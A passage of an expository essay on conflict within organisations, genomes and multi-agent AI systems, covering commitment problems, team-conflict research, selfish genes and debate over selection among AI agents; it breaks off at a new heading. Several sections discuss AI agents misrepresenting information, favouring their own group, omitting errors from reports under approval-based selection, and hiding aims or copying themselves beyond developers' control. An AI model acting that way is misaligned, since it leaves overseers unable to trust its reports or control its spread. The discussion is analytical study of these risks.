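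The firm could instead pay for the skill in advance. If the system will last five more years, the team would lose 150 by sharing what it knows. The firm would gain 400, with 250 from fewer breakdowns and 150 that it no longer has to pay the team. Any single payment between 150 and 400 would leave both better off. But if the firm can spend only 100 this year, it can't offer enough to cover the team's loss.

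In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell identified a similar condition behind many wars. A state that expects to lose power may fight now if its rising rival can't give it enough today to make up for what it will lose later. The rival would like to promise restraint, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

If the firm pays in advance, the team may be the one that cheats. It may teach the system badly, and the firm may not notice until something breaks. The two sides could reduce this risk by exchanging one lesson for one payment at a time, so that neither ever has much to gain by cheating. This works less well if a single lesson reveals most of what makes the team indispensable.

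The 2017 OpenAI dispute seems to have involved a commitment problem. Altman says he didn't believe Musk's promise to give up some control later. If Musk had been given total control, he could have broken that promise.

Commitment problems can also arise when acting first gives an advantage. If a board warns its chief executive that it might dismiss him, he has time to gather support. He might also try to replace hostile board members before they can vote. Both sides may prefer to negotiate a change in how they work together, but each has to worry that the other will use the talks to prepare.

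Some prizes are also hard to share. Two founders can't both have the final say over a company. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound them to it. Powell therefore argued that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. Compensation sometimes solves it, for instance if the founder who gives way receives more shares. Hendrycks notes that such payments work only if they are worth more to the recipient than the prize.

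### Why authority doesn't settle the matter

Hendrycks's account of commitment problems assumes that no higher authority can enforce agreements. States are in roughly this position, but departments have a boss. If sales promises to lend production two people in March, the chief executive can make sure it does.

The boss is much less help when the promise is their own. In the billing example, the firm's management is tempted to break the deal, and the team has nobody above management to appeal to. A court might enforce a written contract with the employees, but courts don't normally hear one department's complaint that headquarters has broken an understanding about its budget. A manager's power to overrule earlier decisions is usually useful, but it also makes the manager's promises less believable. Even an honest manager may leave, and a successor may disagree with what was promised.

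An authority also has to be able to tell whether someone has broken a deal. The chief executive can count the people sales lends to production, but she can't easily tell whether sales has sent the two it would miss least. If the billing team agrees to teach its skill, she may not be able to tell whether it has left out something important.

Organisations can make their promises more believable by handing over the right to decide, as Alonso and colleagues assume, or by following fixed rules that leave managers little discretion. They can also rely on reputation. Suppose the firm has other teams with similar skills, and would gain 40 a year from each after paying it to share. Breaking its promise to the billing team saves 40 a year. If this leads two of the other teams not to share their skills, the firm loses 80, so it does better to keep its promise. But a firm that is about to close or be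 sold has less reason to protect its reputation, and teams may stop believing its promises just when it most needs their cooperation.

### The causes of conflict between AI agents

Clifton applies these ideas to future AI systems in an essay from the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). The series is about whether very capable systems would avoid wasteful conflict by themselves. Clifton calls a conflict costly if another outcome would have been better for everyone involved. He argues informally that, among agents who rationally pursue their goals, every costly conflict has a cause on a short list. All of these causes can occur inside a single organisation.

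| Cause | Example inside a system |
|---|---|
| Private information that agents can't or won't reveal | A department hides its spare staff and can't prove that it will meet a deadline |
| Inability to commit | A team won't share a skill because the firm could then replace it |
| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots | Two founders want the final say |
| Agents settle on a poor arrangement | Two departments keep separate customer records because neither will switch alone |
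| Agents guess wrongly about each other | Two managers each refuse to move a deadline, expecting the other to give way |
| Fear that others will punish cooperation | A manager makes no offer because she thinks her rival attacks anyone who does |

Clifton considers the last cause implausible and doubts that rational agents would settle on an arrangement that is worse for all of them. Organisations seem to do this fairly often, perhaps because their members aren't as rational as the theory assumes.

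Some agents may not see conflict as a loss. A spiteful agent, for instance, counts harm to its rival as a gain. Clifton suggests that developers could produce such agents by accident if they select the ones that do best relative to their opponents. A bonus for outselling a colleague creates the same temptation to harm a rival. Even mild spite makes agreement harder, because it shrinks the range of deals that an agent prefers to fighting.

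AI agents might be better than people at solving the first two problems in the table. Clifton suggests that they could give rivals copies of themselves to inspect, or jointly build a successor designed to carry out an agreement. A developer who controls a whole team of agents has simpler options, which are to show each agent the others' instructions or write a rule into the software that no agent can break.

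Such inspection is less useful when models are opaque, because a developer can read an agent's instructions without knowing how the agent will act on them. Clifton also warns that predicting a complex system's behaviour might require expensive simulations, and that agents in a race may not take the time to make themselves easier to inspect. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between AI and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Developers face both difficulties with their own models too.

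Being better able to make commitments can make conflict worse. An agent that can bind itself to a peace agreement can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Two agents may also commit to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has committed to. Suppose one business unit tells its agent never to accept less than 60% of the computing time, and another tells its agent never to accept less than 50%. No division will satisfy both agents, even if they are completely open and keep their word.

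Clifton suggests that agents in such cases include a fallback in their commitments. If their demands turn out to be incompatible, they move to another agreed way of bargaining. The two business units could, for example, agree beforehand that an operator will divide the time if their agents can't. A common authority can solve this problem fairly easily, provided someone sets up the procedure before the agents commit.

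AI agents can already use private information strategically. Hendrycks gives the example of Cicero, an agent Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about war and negotiation. He says its success depended on misrepresenting some information to other players. But Diplomacy players are rivals, so Cicero's behaviour isn't good evidence that sub-agents working on a shared task would mislead one another.

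An experimenter could look for this by dividing the facts needed for a decision among several agents and telling them all to find the best answer for the team. Any mistakes would then be like those of the two salespeople who can't compare offers. The experimenter could then repeat the task, giving each agent a reason to prefer a different answer. If the agents shared less or distorted what they knew, the extra mistakes would be evidence of conflicting goals.

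## How unclear roles, status and group identity cause conflict in human teams

People also quarrel about whose job something is, who ranks above whom and which group they belong to, often when they have little to gain. Most of the explanations so far assume instead that people pursue their own interests sensibly, so that better incentives, information or promises would get them to cooperate. Researchers have studied quarrels over roles, status and group identity mainly by giving teams questionnaires, and occasionally by setting up groups and observing them.

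### Unclear and contradictory roles

In *Organizational Stress*, Robert Kahn and colleagues (1964) treated a job as a set of other people's expectations. A nurse's role, for instance, consists of what doctors, patients, managers and other nurses expect her to do. She faces role conflict when meeting one expectation makes it harder to meet another, and role ambiguity when she doesn't know what people expect.

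A single manager can create role conflict by wanting a report checked more carefully and finished sooner. Two people can create it by wanting different things from the same employee, like the product managers who shared an engineer. A job may also clash with another role, such as being a parent, or with the person's own values. In the national survey by Kahn and colleagues, nearly half of American workers said they were sometimes caught between people who wanted different things from them. About a third were troubled by not knowing the limits of their responsibilities.

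Suppose a company asks a designer and an engineer to build a booking page without saying who decides how it works. The designer removes a box from the form to make it simpler, and the engineer puts it back because the database needs it. Each thinks the decision was theirs, so each feels overruled. At first they are only confused about their roles, and their manager could end the dispute by saying who decides. After a few rounds, though, each may conclude that the other doesn't respect their judgement. Whoever isn't chosen to decide will then take it as a defeat, so naming one of them may make the quarrel worse.

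Ambiguity seems to go with poor performance more than contradictory demands do. Tubre and Collins (2000) pooled studies of individual workers and found that role ambiguity had an average correlation of −0.21 with job performance, compared with −0.07 for role conflict. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that as one measure rises, the other tends to fall.)

### What teams disagree about

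In the 1990s the organisational psychologist Karen Jehn divided conflict within teams into three kinds, based on what people disagree about. Two editors at the same magazine could have all three.

- **Task conflict** concerns the content of the work. The editors disagree about whether an article's argument holds up.
- **Relationship conflict** is personal friction. One editor finds the other arrogant.
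- **Process conflict** concerns how to organise the work. Neither editor thinks it is their job to phone the author.

Unclear roles usually show up as process conflict. De Wit (2013) explains in *The paradox of intragroup conflict* that this kind of conflict easily becomes personal because people may feel insulted by an assignment they think is beneath them.

Bendersky and Hays (2012) added status conflict, a struggle over rank within the team, to the types of team conflict. Only one of two editors can outrank the other, even if both improve the article. People competing for rank may also withhold useful information. A status dispute can look like task conflict from outside, because an editor who wants to seem cleverer than her colleague will often criticise his articles.

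Researchers usually measure these conflicts with Jehn's questionnaires. For relationship conflict, team members answer questions such as "How much friction is present in your work group?" For task conflict, they say how often people disagree about the work. The researcher averages the members' answers into a team score, then checks whether teams with higher scores perform better or worse.

A team's average friction rating doesn't show how much its members disagree. If all four members of a team rate its friction as 3 out of 5, the average is 3. The average is also 3 if two members answer 1 and two answer 5, although half the team sees a serious problem and the other half sees none.

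The task questions also don't measure why people disagree, so a team can get the same score whether its members have clashing goals or disagree only about the facts, as the engineers did about a seal.

### The changing verdict on task conflict

Jehn argued that task conflict could help teams doing complex work, because people examine a problem more carefully when someone disagrees with them. By 2000, management textbooks taught that task conflict was mostly useful and relationship conflict was harmful.

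To test this, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined the results of 30 studies in a meta-analysis, *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*. They found that task conflict was about as strongly associated with poor performance as relationship conflict was. They excluded the largest outlier from the task conflict calculation. It was one of Jehn's own studies, from 1994, which had found a strong positive correlation between task conflict and performance.

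Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Jehn published a larger meta-analysis of 116 studies and 8,880 groups in 2012, and found almost no overall connection between task conflict and performance. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, covers 268 separate samples and reports a slightly negative correlation. It is also the first to include status conflict.

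| Meta-analysis | Task | Relationship | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart (2003) | −0.23 (25 samples, 1,726 teams) | −0.22 (24 samples, 1,808 teams) | n/a | n/a |
| De Wit and colleagues (2012) | −0.01 (95 samples, 7,201 teams) | −0.16 (80 samples, 5,369 teams) | −0.15 (24 samples, 1,752 teams) | n/a |
| Yuan and colleagues (2026) | −0.09 (211 samples, 17,667 teams) | −0.28 (204 samples, 17,792 teams) | −0.33 (40 samples, 3,136 teams) | −0.38 (15 samples, 1,264 teams) |

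A few of the studies in the 2003 analysis counted individuals rather than teams. The correlations are modest. The square of each correlation is the share of the variation in performance associated with that kind of conflict, which is under 1% for task conflict in the 2026 analysis and about 14% for status conflict. The status figure comes from only 15 samples, so it may change with more studies.

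The 2012 result differed from the 2003 one mainly because the new studies covered different teams. When de Wit and his colleagues analysed only the studies available in 2003, they found the same general pattern as De Dreu and Weingart. By the 2012 analysis, the number of studies of teams that mainly made decisions had risen from 5 to 23. There was also more research on top management teams, where the correlation between task conflict and performance was 0.09, compared with −0.21 for teams lower in the organisation.

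Yuan and colleagues' results are more negative partly because of a statistical adjustment, although they attribute the change to the larger body of evidence. All three meta-analyses increase the size of their correlations to allow for imprecise measurement, and the 2026 increase is larger because it also allows for teammates giving different answers about the same team. Before any adjustment, the correlation for relationship conflict went only from −0.15 in 2012 to −0.20 in 2026.

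### When disagreement about the work helps

The averages combine very different situations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation between task conflict and performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80% of settings, so some teams probably benefit from arguing about their work.

All three meta-analyses found that task conflict is more strongly linked to poor performance when it comes with relationship conflict. In the 2003 analysis, the correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.35 in studies where the two types of conflict tended to occur together and −0.10 in studies where they occurred together less. The 2026 figures imply a correlation close to zero if task and relationship conflict are only weakly related, and about −0.25 if they nearly always occur together. A likely reason is that people who already dislike each other take criticism of their work as a personal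 attack. De Dreu and Weingart point to earlier research in which teams with more trust were better at keeping task and relationship conflict separate.

The result also depends on the measure of performance. In the 2026 analysis, task conflict correlated at −0.21 with how well teams met their goals, but at 0.05 with innovation and 0.19 with decision quality. Neither positive figure is reliably different from zero, and the one for decision quality comes from only eight samples.

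Research has not consistently supported other conditions. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict did the least harm in production teams with routine work, which contradicted Jehn's theory. The 2012 analysis found no clear difference between types of work. In the 2026 analysis, production and service teams did worst, and the earlier advantage for top managers disappeared. Managers therefore have more reason to keep arguments from becoming personal than to encourage more of them.

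### What the questionnaires can't show

A correlation between conflict and poor performance doesn't show which caused the other. Suppose a team loses an important client and its members blame one another. A researcher who surveys them the next week will find a lot of friction and poor results, but the poor results came first. An incompetent manager could also cause both. De Dreu and Weingart raised the possibility in 2003 that poor performance causes conflict, and all the studies they combined had measured conflict rather than created it.

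The timing of measurements helps to test whether conflict causes poor performance. In the 2026 analysis, the average correlation between task conflict and performance was about −0.17 in studies that measured both at the same time, but about −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in studies that measured performance later. Much of the apparent harm from task conflict may therefore come from struggling teams reporting more disagreement. For relationship conflict, the timing made little difference. This strengthens the case that personal friction harms performance, although a bad manager could still cause both the friction and the poor performance.

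Self-ratings can also skew the results, because someone who is unhappy with a team may rate both its atmosphere and its work badly. Both correlations were more negative when team members judged their own performance.

Experiments can test causes more directly. De Dreu and Weingart cite work by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), in which groups made better decisions when their members started out with different preferences. They also cite Carnevale and Probst (1998), who found that people expecting a hostile negotiation thought less creatively and flexibly than people who expected no conflict. These experiments support the idea that hostility is harmful but differences of opinion can be useful. However, the experiments were short, and the participants didn't have to keep working together afterwards.

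### Two groups of boys at Robbers Cave

The best-known attempt to create conflict between groups took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues chose 22 boys aged about eleven, from similar families, who didn't know one another. They split them into two groups and kept the groups apart for about a week. Each group made its own rules, and they named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles.

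The researchers, posing as camp staff, then announced a tournament with a trophy, medals and pocket knives for the winning group and nothing for the losers. The Eagles soon burned the Rattlers' flag, the two groups raided each other's cabins, and when the Eagles won the tournament, the Rattlers took their prizes. By then, only about 6% of the friends the Rattlers chose were Eagles, and about 8% of the friends the Eagles chose were Rattlers.

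Sherif first tried bringing the groups together for meals and films, but they insulted each other and threw food. He then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and all the boys had to search for the fault. They also pooled their money to hire a film and pulled together on a rope to start a truck that was supposed to fetch their food. After several such tasks, about 36% of the Rattlers' friendship choices and 23% of the Eagles' were boys from the other group.

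*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif et al., 1961) concluded that competition for prizes only one group could win had caused hostility between two groups of boys at a summer camp, and that shared goals had reduced it. But the study had no comparison camp without a tournament. The boys had also begun to resent the other group as intruders before the competition started, which weakens the claim that competition caused the hostility.

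The researchers also steered what happened. They reported including events judged by staff, such as cabin inspections, so that they could keep the scores close. They blocked the water supply themselves. Michael Billig, a social psychologist, argued in 1976 that the researchers were a third group at the camp, and the most powerful one.

Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) uses archives and interviews to describe an earlier attempt, in New York State in 1953. The boys had become friends before Sherif divided them into groups. The staff secretly damaged property and took belongings so that each group would blame the other, but the boys came to suspect the adults, and Sherif abandoned the study.

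Competing for a prize therefore does not always turn groups against each other. Robbers Cave is better evidence of what people in charge can bring about when they separate groups, set the prizes and control the information each group gets. Managers who set up contests between departments have similar powers, and can also give departments work they can only finish together.

### Favouring a group that means nothing

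Henri Tajfel (1970) showed that people favour their own group even when the groups have no shared history and are not competing. His method, the minimal-group experiment, assigns people to groups at random and asks them to divide rewards between two other people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) notes that people often favour the member of their own group, although they know nothing else about either recipient. Tajfel's participants could not keep any of the money, so self-interest does not explain their choices well. However, favouritism in dividing rewards is much milder than open conflict, and the method does not show that group labels alone lead to such conflict.

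Several research teams have tried versions of this experiment on language models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds. In the original version, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep none. The label alone produced a gap of 6 to 9 points between the two shares (a gap of 6 means a split of 8 to 2). Ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing to this gap.

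When the experimenters let the agents keep points, the gap shrank in all twelve models that had shown one, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. The experimenters concluded that the large effect arose mostly because the task let agents show favouritism without giving up any points of their own. But part of the drop may be arithmetic, since an agent that keeps seven points has only three left to divide unequally.

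The experimenters also gave agents scripted histories of how their group had behaved. In all fifteen models tested, favouritism nearly vanished when the group had shared equally, and it reversed when the group had favoured outsiders. The agents seem to have been copying their group's behaviour more than showing loyalty to it. If agents in working teams do the same, a developer could reduce favouritism by showing them examples of fair treatment, but they might also copy the bias from a few early exchanges.

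In practice, groups of agents are more likely to differ in meaningful ways. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) replaces the arbitrary labels with personas, the characters that agents are told to play, and has each agent deal with one peer whose persona is similar to its own and one whose persona isn't. This is more realistic, but the results are harder to interpret, because an agent might have a good reason to trust a peer with a relevant background.

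*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* examines the same bias against humans and describes it as depending on the agent's beliefs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) studies whether an agent's willingness to go along with others depends on who they are. An agent that accepts a wrong answer because it came from its own group could harm the team's work even if all the agents share a goal.

The closest test of a working team is *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). It puts models from different families together in games that the team wins or loses as a whole, lets them write freely to one another, and varies only whether they can see each other's family. As the title states, cooperation suffered when they could. Developers can easily remove these labels, but other cues may remain. Laurito and colleagues (2025), cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that language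 models favour text written by language models, so an agent's writing may affect how others treat it even when they haven't been told what it is.

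## How selection among the parts can work against the whole

Unlike managers, delegates and rival teams, some parts of a system have no goals. They can still come into conflict with the whole if some of them get copied more often than others for reasons that have little to do with how well the whole does. Genes are the clearest case. Biologists often use a gene's "interests" as shorthand for whatever leaves more copies of that gene in the next generation.

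### Genes that pass only through mothers

Most of an animal's or plant's genes are in the nucleus of its cells and come from both parents. A few are in the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. These genes usually come from the mother alone, so males usually don't pass them on. If a mutation in them harms males but not females, natural selection can't directly remove it, because the females who pass it on have as many offspring as other females. Biologists call this the Mother's Curse.

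In plants, such a mutation can spread as well as persist. Most flowering plants make both pollen and seeds, and their mitochondria typically travel only in the seeds. Ågren and Clark (2018) explain in *Selfish genetic elements* that a mitochondrial mutation therefore spreads if it shifts a plant's resources from pollen to seeds. Many such mutations stop the plant from making working pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility.

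Suppose each plant makes 10 seeds, and its pollen fathers another 10 on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation then stops one plant from making pollen and raises the number of seeds it makes to 13. The plant passes its mitochondrial genes to every seed it makes, so the mitochondrial gene now reaches 13 seeds instead of 10. A plant passes a gene in the nucleus to half the seeds it makes and half of those it fathers, so that gene now reaches 6.5 seeds instead of 10.

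Any nuclear gene that restores pollen production will therefore spread. These restorer genes, as botanists call them, generally work by reducing the activity of the mitochondrial gene that causes the sterility. Their advantage grows as pollen becomes scarce. If half the plants have stopped making pollen, each of the others fathers 23 seeds on average instead of 10.

Botanists have observed cytoplasmic male sterility in more than 150 plant species, according to *MutS HOMOLOG1 silencing mediates ORF220 substoichiometric shifting and causes male sterility*. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* describes populations in which the conflict is hidden because every plant carries both the sterility gene and its restorer, and so makes pollen normally. The sterility reappears only when someone crosses these plants with a population that lacks the restorer.

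The evidence from animals is weaker. Patel, Miriyala and colleagues (2016), in *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility*, bred 12 lines of fruit flies for 35 generations. In every generation, they mated the females with males from the original stock instead of their brothers, so a line's survival didn't depend on whether its own males were fertile. In one line, the males came to have fewer offspring, while the females remained as fertile as before. The cause was a single mitochondrial mutation, which some nuclear backgrounds could fully counteract.

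The mutation was already present in the original stock, where about 59% of the mitochondrial DNA carried it, compared with 98% in the affected line. It did not make females noticeably more fertile or take over the other lines, so it may have taken over this one by chance. The experiment shows that a mutation can harm males alone, but not that such mutations spread as readily as the ones in plants.

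Researchers disagree about how common the Mother's Curse is in animals. Carnegie, Reuter and colleagues (2021) tested 81 combinations of mitochondrial and nuclear genomes in fruit flies and called the effect pervasive in their paper's title. But Montooth, Dhawanjewar and Meiklejohn (2019) studied one harmful combination in detail and found that it generally harmed females more than males. A later review, *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging*, finds supporting evidence in relatively few kinds of animals and plants, and contradictory results in many of those.

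### Change within groups and change between groups

Genes in an organism, workers in a firm and animals in a herd can all gain at the expense of the group that contains them. In the early 1970s, the geneticist George Price worked out an equation that separates this effect from the advantage that a well-functioning group has over other groups. For groups of equal size, it is:

W × Δp = Cov(Wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(Wᵢ × Δpᵢ)

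Here, pᵢ is the share of cooperators in group i, and Wᵢ is the group's average number of offspring per member. W is the same average for the whole population, and Δp is the change in the overall share of cooperators from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov, measures change between groups. It is positive when groups with a larger share of cooperators have more offspring per member. The last term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups that grow faster.

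Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with 8 cooperators and the other with 2. Each member's number of offspring is 1 plus the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it cooperates. Offspring behave the same way as their parent.

| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring of each cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | n/a |
| Offspring of each non-cooperator | 1.8 | 1.2 | n/a |
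| All offspring of cooperators | 12.8 | 2.0 | 14.8 |
| All offspring | 16.4 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| Share of cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of cooperators after | 78% | 17% | 53% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group that has most of them grows faster. In the equation, the between-group term is 0.072 and the within-group term is −0.032. Dividing their sum, 0.04, by the average of 1.4 offspring gives a rise of about 3 percentage points.

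If each group instead starts with 5 cooperators, the groups grow equally fast and the covariance is zero. Only the decline within the groups remains, which lowers the share of cooperators from 50% to 46%. Both cases have the same number of cooperators, and each cooperator gives up the same amount, so the difference comes entirely from how the cooperators are distributed between the groups.

The gain in the first case doesn't last if the two groups stay separate. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 60% after five generations, then falls towards zero, because by then the more cooperative group makes up most of the population and cooperators' share of that group is still shrinking. Cooperation can keep spreading only if something repeatedly brings cooperators together in new groups or stops non-cooperators from increasing their share within each group.

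The evolutionary biologist George Williams concluded from this kind of reasoning in 1966 that a group will evolve traits that make it work well only if there is selection among groups, and that selection among its members tends to undermine those traits. Wilson (2024) calls this Williams' Rule. Similarly, staff who lobby for promotion might rise faster than their colleagues in every department of a company, even though the departments with the least lobbying grow fastest. Whether lobbying becomes more common in the company then depends on which effect is larger.

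### How organisms keep their parts in line

An organism contains far more parts than any firm, yet they usually work together well. One reason is that all the cells in an animal's body come from one fertilised egg, so they carry almost the same genes. In the example above, the loss within a group is 0.2 × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ), which is zero when everyone in the group is alike. Selection cannot favour some members of such a group over others until a mutation makes them differ. Cancer begins in this way, when mutated cells multiply faster than their neighbours.

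Genes also cooperate because they share a route into the next generation. Each gene in the nucleus normally has the same 50% chance of getting into each offspring, so it can usually gain only by helping the organism have more offspring. Mitochondrial genes are passed on by a different route, which is why they conflict with nuclear genes.

Ågren and Clark describe how selfish genetic elements, genes that increase their own transmission to the detriment of other genes, depend on sex between unrelated individuals. In a species that reproduces without sex, such a gene stays in the family line it harms and tends to die out with that line. Sex lets the gene spread to other family lines, so it can survive even if the original line dies out.

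Passing everything on by a single route can prevent one conflict but create another. If mitochondria came from both parents, different kinds would compete inside the same cell, and the winners might be those that copied themselves fastest rather than those that supplied the most energy. Many biologists think inheritance through one parent evolved to prevent this, although others dispute it. But inheritance through one parent also allows mitochondrial genes to harm males. *Conflict in the evolution of genomes, cells* (Lachmann et al., 2003) makes the broader point that organisms consist of layers of cooperation, and that a new partnership at one layer can start a conflict at a lower one.

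Organisms also have ways of suppressing parts that benefit at the expense of the whole. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that a selfish gene harms nearly all the other genes in the organism, so a mutation in any of them that suppresses it will tend to spread. There are so many other genes that they will usually suppress it. He called this the "parliament of genes".

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) tested Leigh's idea with mathematical models. Suppose an animal would normally have 100 offspring, and 50 of them would inherit any given gene. A selfish gene changes the animal's behaviour so that it has only 90 offspring, but 60% of them inherit the gene. The selfish gene spreads because it now reaches 54 offspring, while every other gene reaches only 45.

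Suppose a mutation elsewhere in the genome switches the selfish gene off, but leaves the animal with 4 fewer offspring. The animal has 96, and 48 of them inherit the suppressor, compared with 45 if the selfish gene had stayed on, so the suppressor spreads too. If switching the selfish gene off meant 12 fewer offspring, only 44 would inherit the suppressor, and it would die out. A suppressor therefore spreads only when it reduces the animal's offspring by less than the selfish gene does.

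Selfish genes therefore either do little damage or provoke a response. Scott and West also found that more damaging genes generally disappear faster, and that selection among selfish genes tends to make them more damaging and so easier to suppress. In their simulations, the majority of genes generally prevailed regardless of genome size or mutation rate.

Real genomes are less orderly than the model. *Ancient gene drives* points out that some selfish genes seem to have survived at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years. Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome, make up 30–80% of the DNA of many animals and plants. Most of their insertions seem fairly harmless, as the model would predict, but some cause diseases such as haemophilia.

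Enforcement of this kind exists well beyond genes. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) reviewed cooperation at every level from genomes to animal societies and found that it often relies on mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour. Their examples include the silencing of transposable elements, defences against cancer, and insect colonies whose workers police one another. Honeybee workers, for instance, eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so a worker gains little by laying any. The paper's models also predict that enforcement should evolve widely.

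A collection of examples shows that enforcement is common, but not how much cooperation would survive without it. The plant crosses come closer to testing this, because they separate the sterility gene from its restorer, and the plants stop making pollen.

### What selection could copy in AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that similar forces could shape AI. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only variation between individuals, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast the variants spread, so it can happen without genes.

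Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, developers will base new agents on old ones, and the more useful agents will spread further. He also expects selfish agents to have an advantage. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so a firm using the first may outcompete a firm using the second. He adds that AI generations could pass in minutes, which would leave little time to notice and correct a change.

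His main concern is conflict between AI and humanity, but he extends the argument to conflict inside a system. If an agent delegates parts of its task to other agents, those agents may have been shaped to preserve themselves or gain influence. He compares them to gut bacteria, which help digest food but can multiply out of control and cause illness when antibiotics kill their competitors. Some of his other examples have little to do with selection. In 2010, one US agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less saturated fat. The government had divided its goal badly, and the conflict didn't require either agency to spread or outcompete the other.

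Several things in a language-model team could play the part of genes.

| What gets copied | How it spreads | How it could spread while harming the team |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour | A developer builds new models from a popular one | Users prefer a model that flatters them |
| Prompts, the written instructions an agent receives | Staff reuse the instructions of highly rated agents | Instructions to sound confident win approval and hide doubts |
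| Stored memories | Agents read notes that earlier agents left | A note recommends skipping a slow but important test |
| Habits of work | Agents imitate each other, or a firm makes a routine standard | Agents pass work on quickly, and errors build up later |

The idea that selection acts on firms has a long history in economics. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) draws on earlier work that treats a firm's routines as its genes, because they store what the firm knows and change under competition. It applies this idea to firms that use AI agents, and argues that selection between groups can favour good ways of working together that selection on individual agents would miss.

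Suppose a firm runs 100 agents, and 5 of them tend to leave their own errors out of their reports. Reviewers approve 90% of these agents' reports and 80% of the others'. Each week, the firm replaces all its agents with copies, in proportion to how often reviewers approved the originals' reports. After 25 weeks, about half the agents tend to leave out their errors. This can happen even if none of the agents wants approval or knows that the firm is copying them.

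Traits can pass from one AI agent to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same model on those lists, after removing everything except the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. Agents can also pick up behaviour by reading, as the agents in arbitrarily named groups did when they copied the behaviour in their group's scripted history.

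These results support Lewontin's condition that later versions resemble earlier ones. But Hendrycks's conclusion depends on harmful traits spreading faster than useful ones when developers choose which agents to copy, and the results don't show this.

### Natural selection or breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but reject what Hendrycks infers from them. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs, because they often stop aggressive ones from breeding. Selfishness is common in wild animals because nobody chooses which of them reproduce.

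Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In the most typical cases, changes are small and undirected, and offspring inherit their traits only from their parents. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow ideas from one another. Above all, people decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich therefore regard today's AI systems as domesticated, meaning that humans control their reproduction. They stress that this doesn't make the systems safe, since an army could breed lethal ones.

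They also accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, and then relies on the behaviour of wild animals to predict the result. The word "selfish" causes a similar problem. Hendrycks uses it for any behaviour that spreads an AI system at others' expense, such as taking over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even applies the word to systems that help people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. Such systems may well spread, but we can't infer from this whether they would resist being switched off.

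Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has not made other risky technologies more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and regulation has helped make both flying and nuclear power much safer. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. But they note that farmers bred plants and animals successfully for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

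A capable AI system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is nearly circular, because a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them. They add that natural selection would explain those aims only if they built up gradually over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against them.

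This answer is more convincing about scheming than about the agents that leave out their errors. Those agents need no hidden aims, and they count as domesticated because the firm controls every copy. The firm wants accurate reports but selects for approval, because approval is what it can observe. Dog breeders made a similar mistake when they selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, which left many of these dogs struggling to breathe. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that market competition will produce domineering AI, but human control over copying doesn't prevent selection for smaller faults that reviewers miss.

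Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, those best at surviving would spread, whatever their developers wanted. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. But they think sufficiently intelligent systems might even then plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. To keep AI domesticated, they argue, humans must always decide which systems get copied and which get discarded.

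## Whether a single AI model can be in conflict with itself

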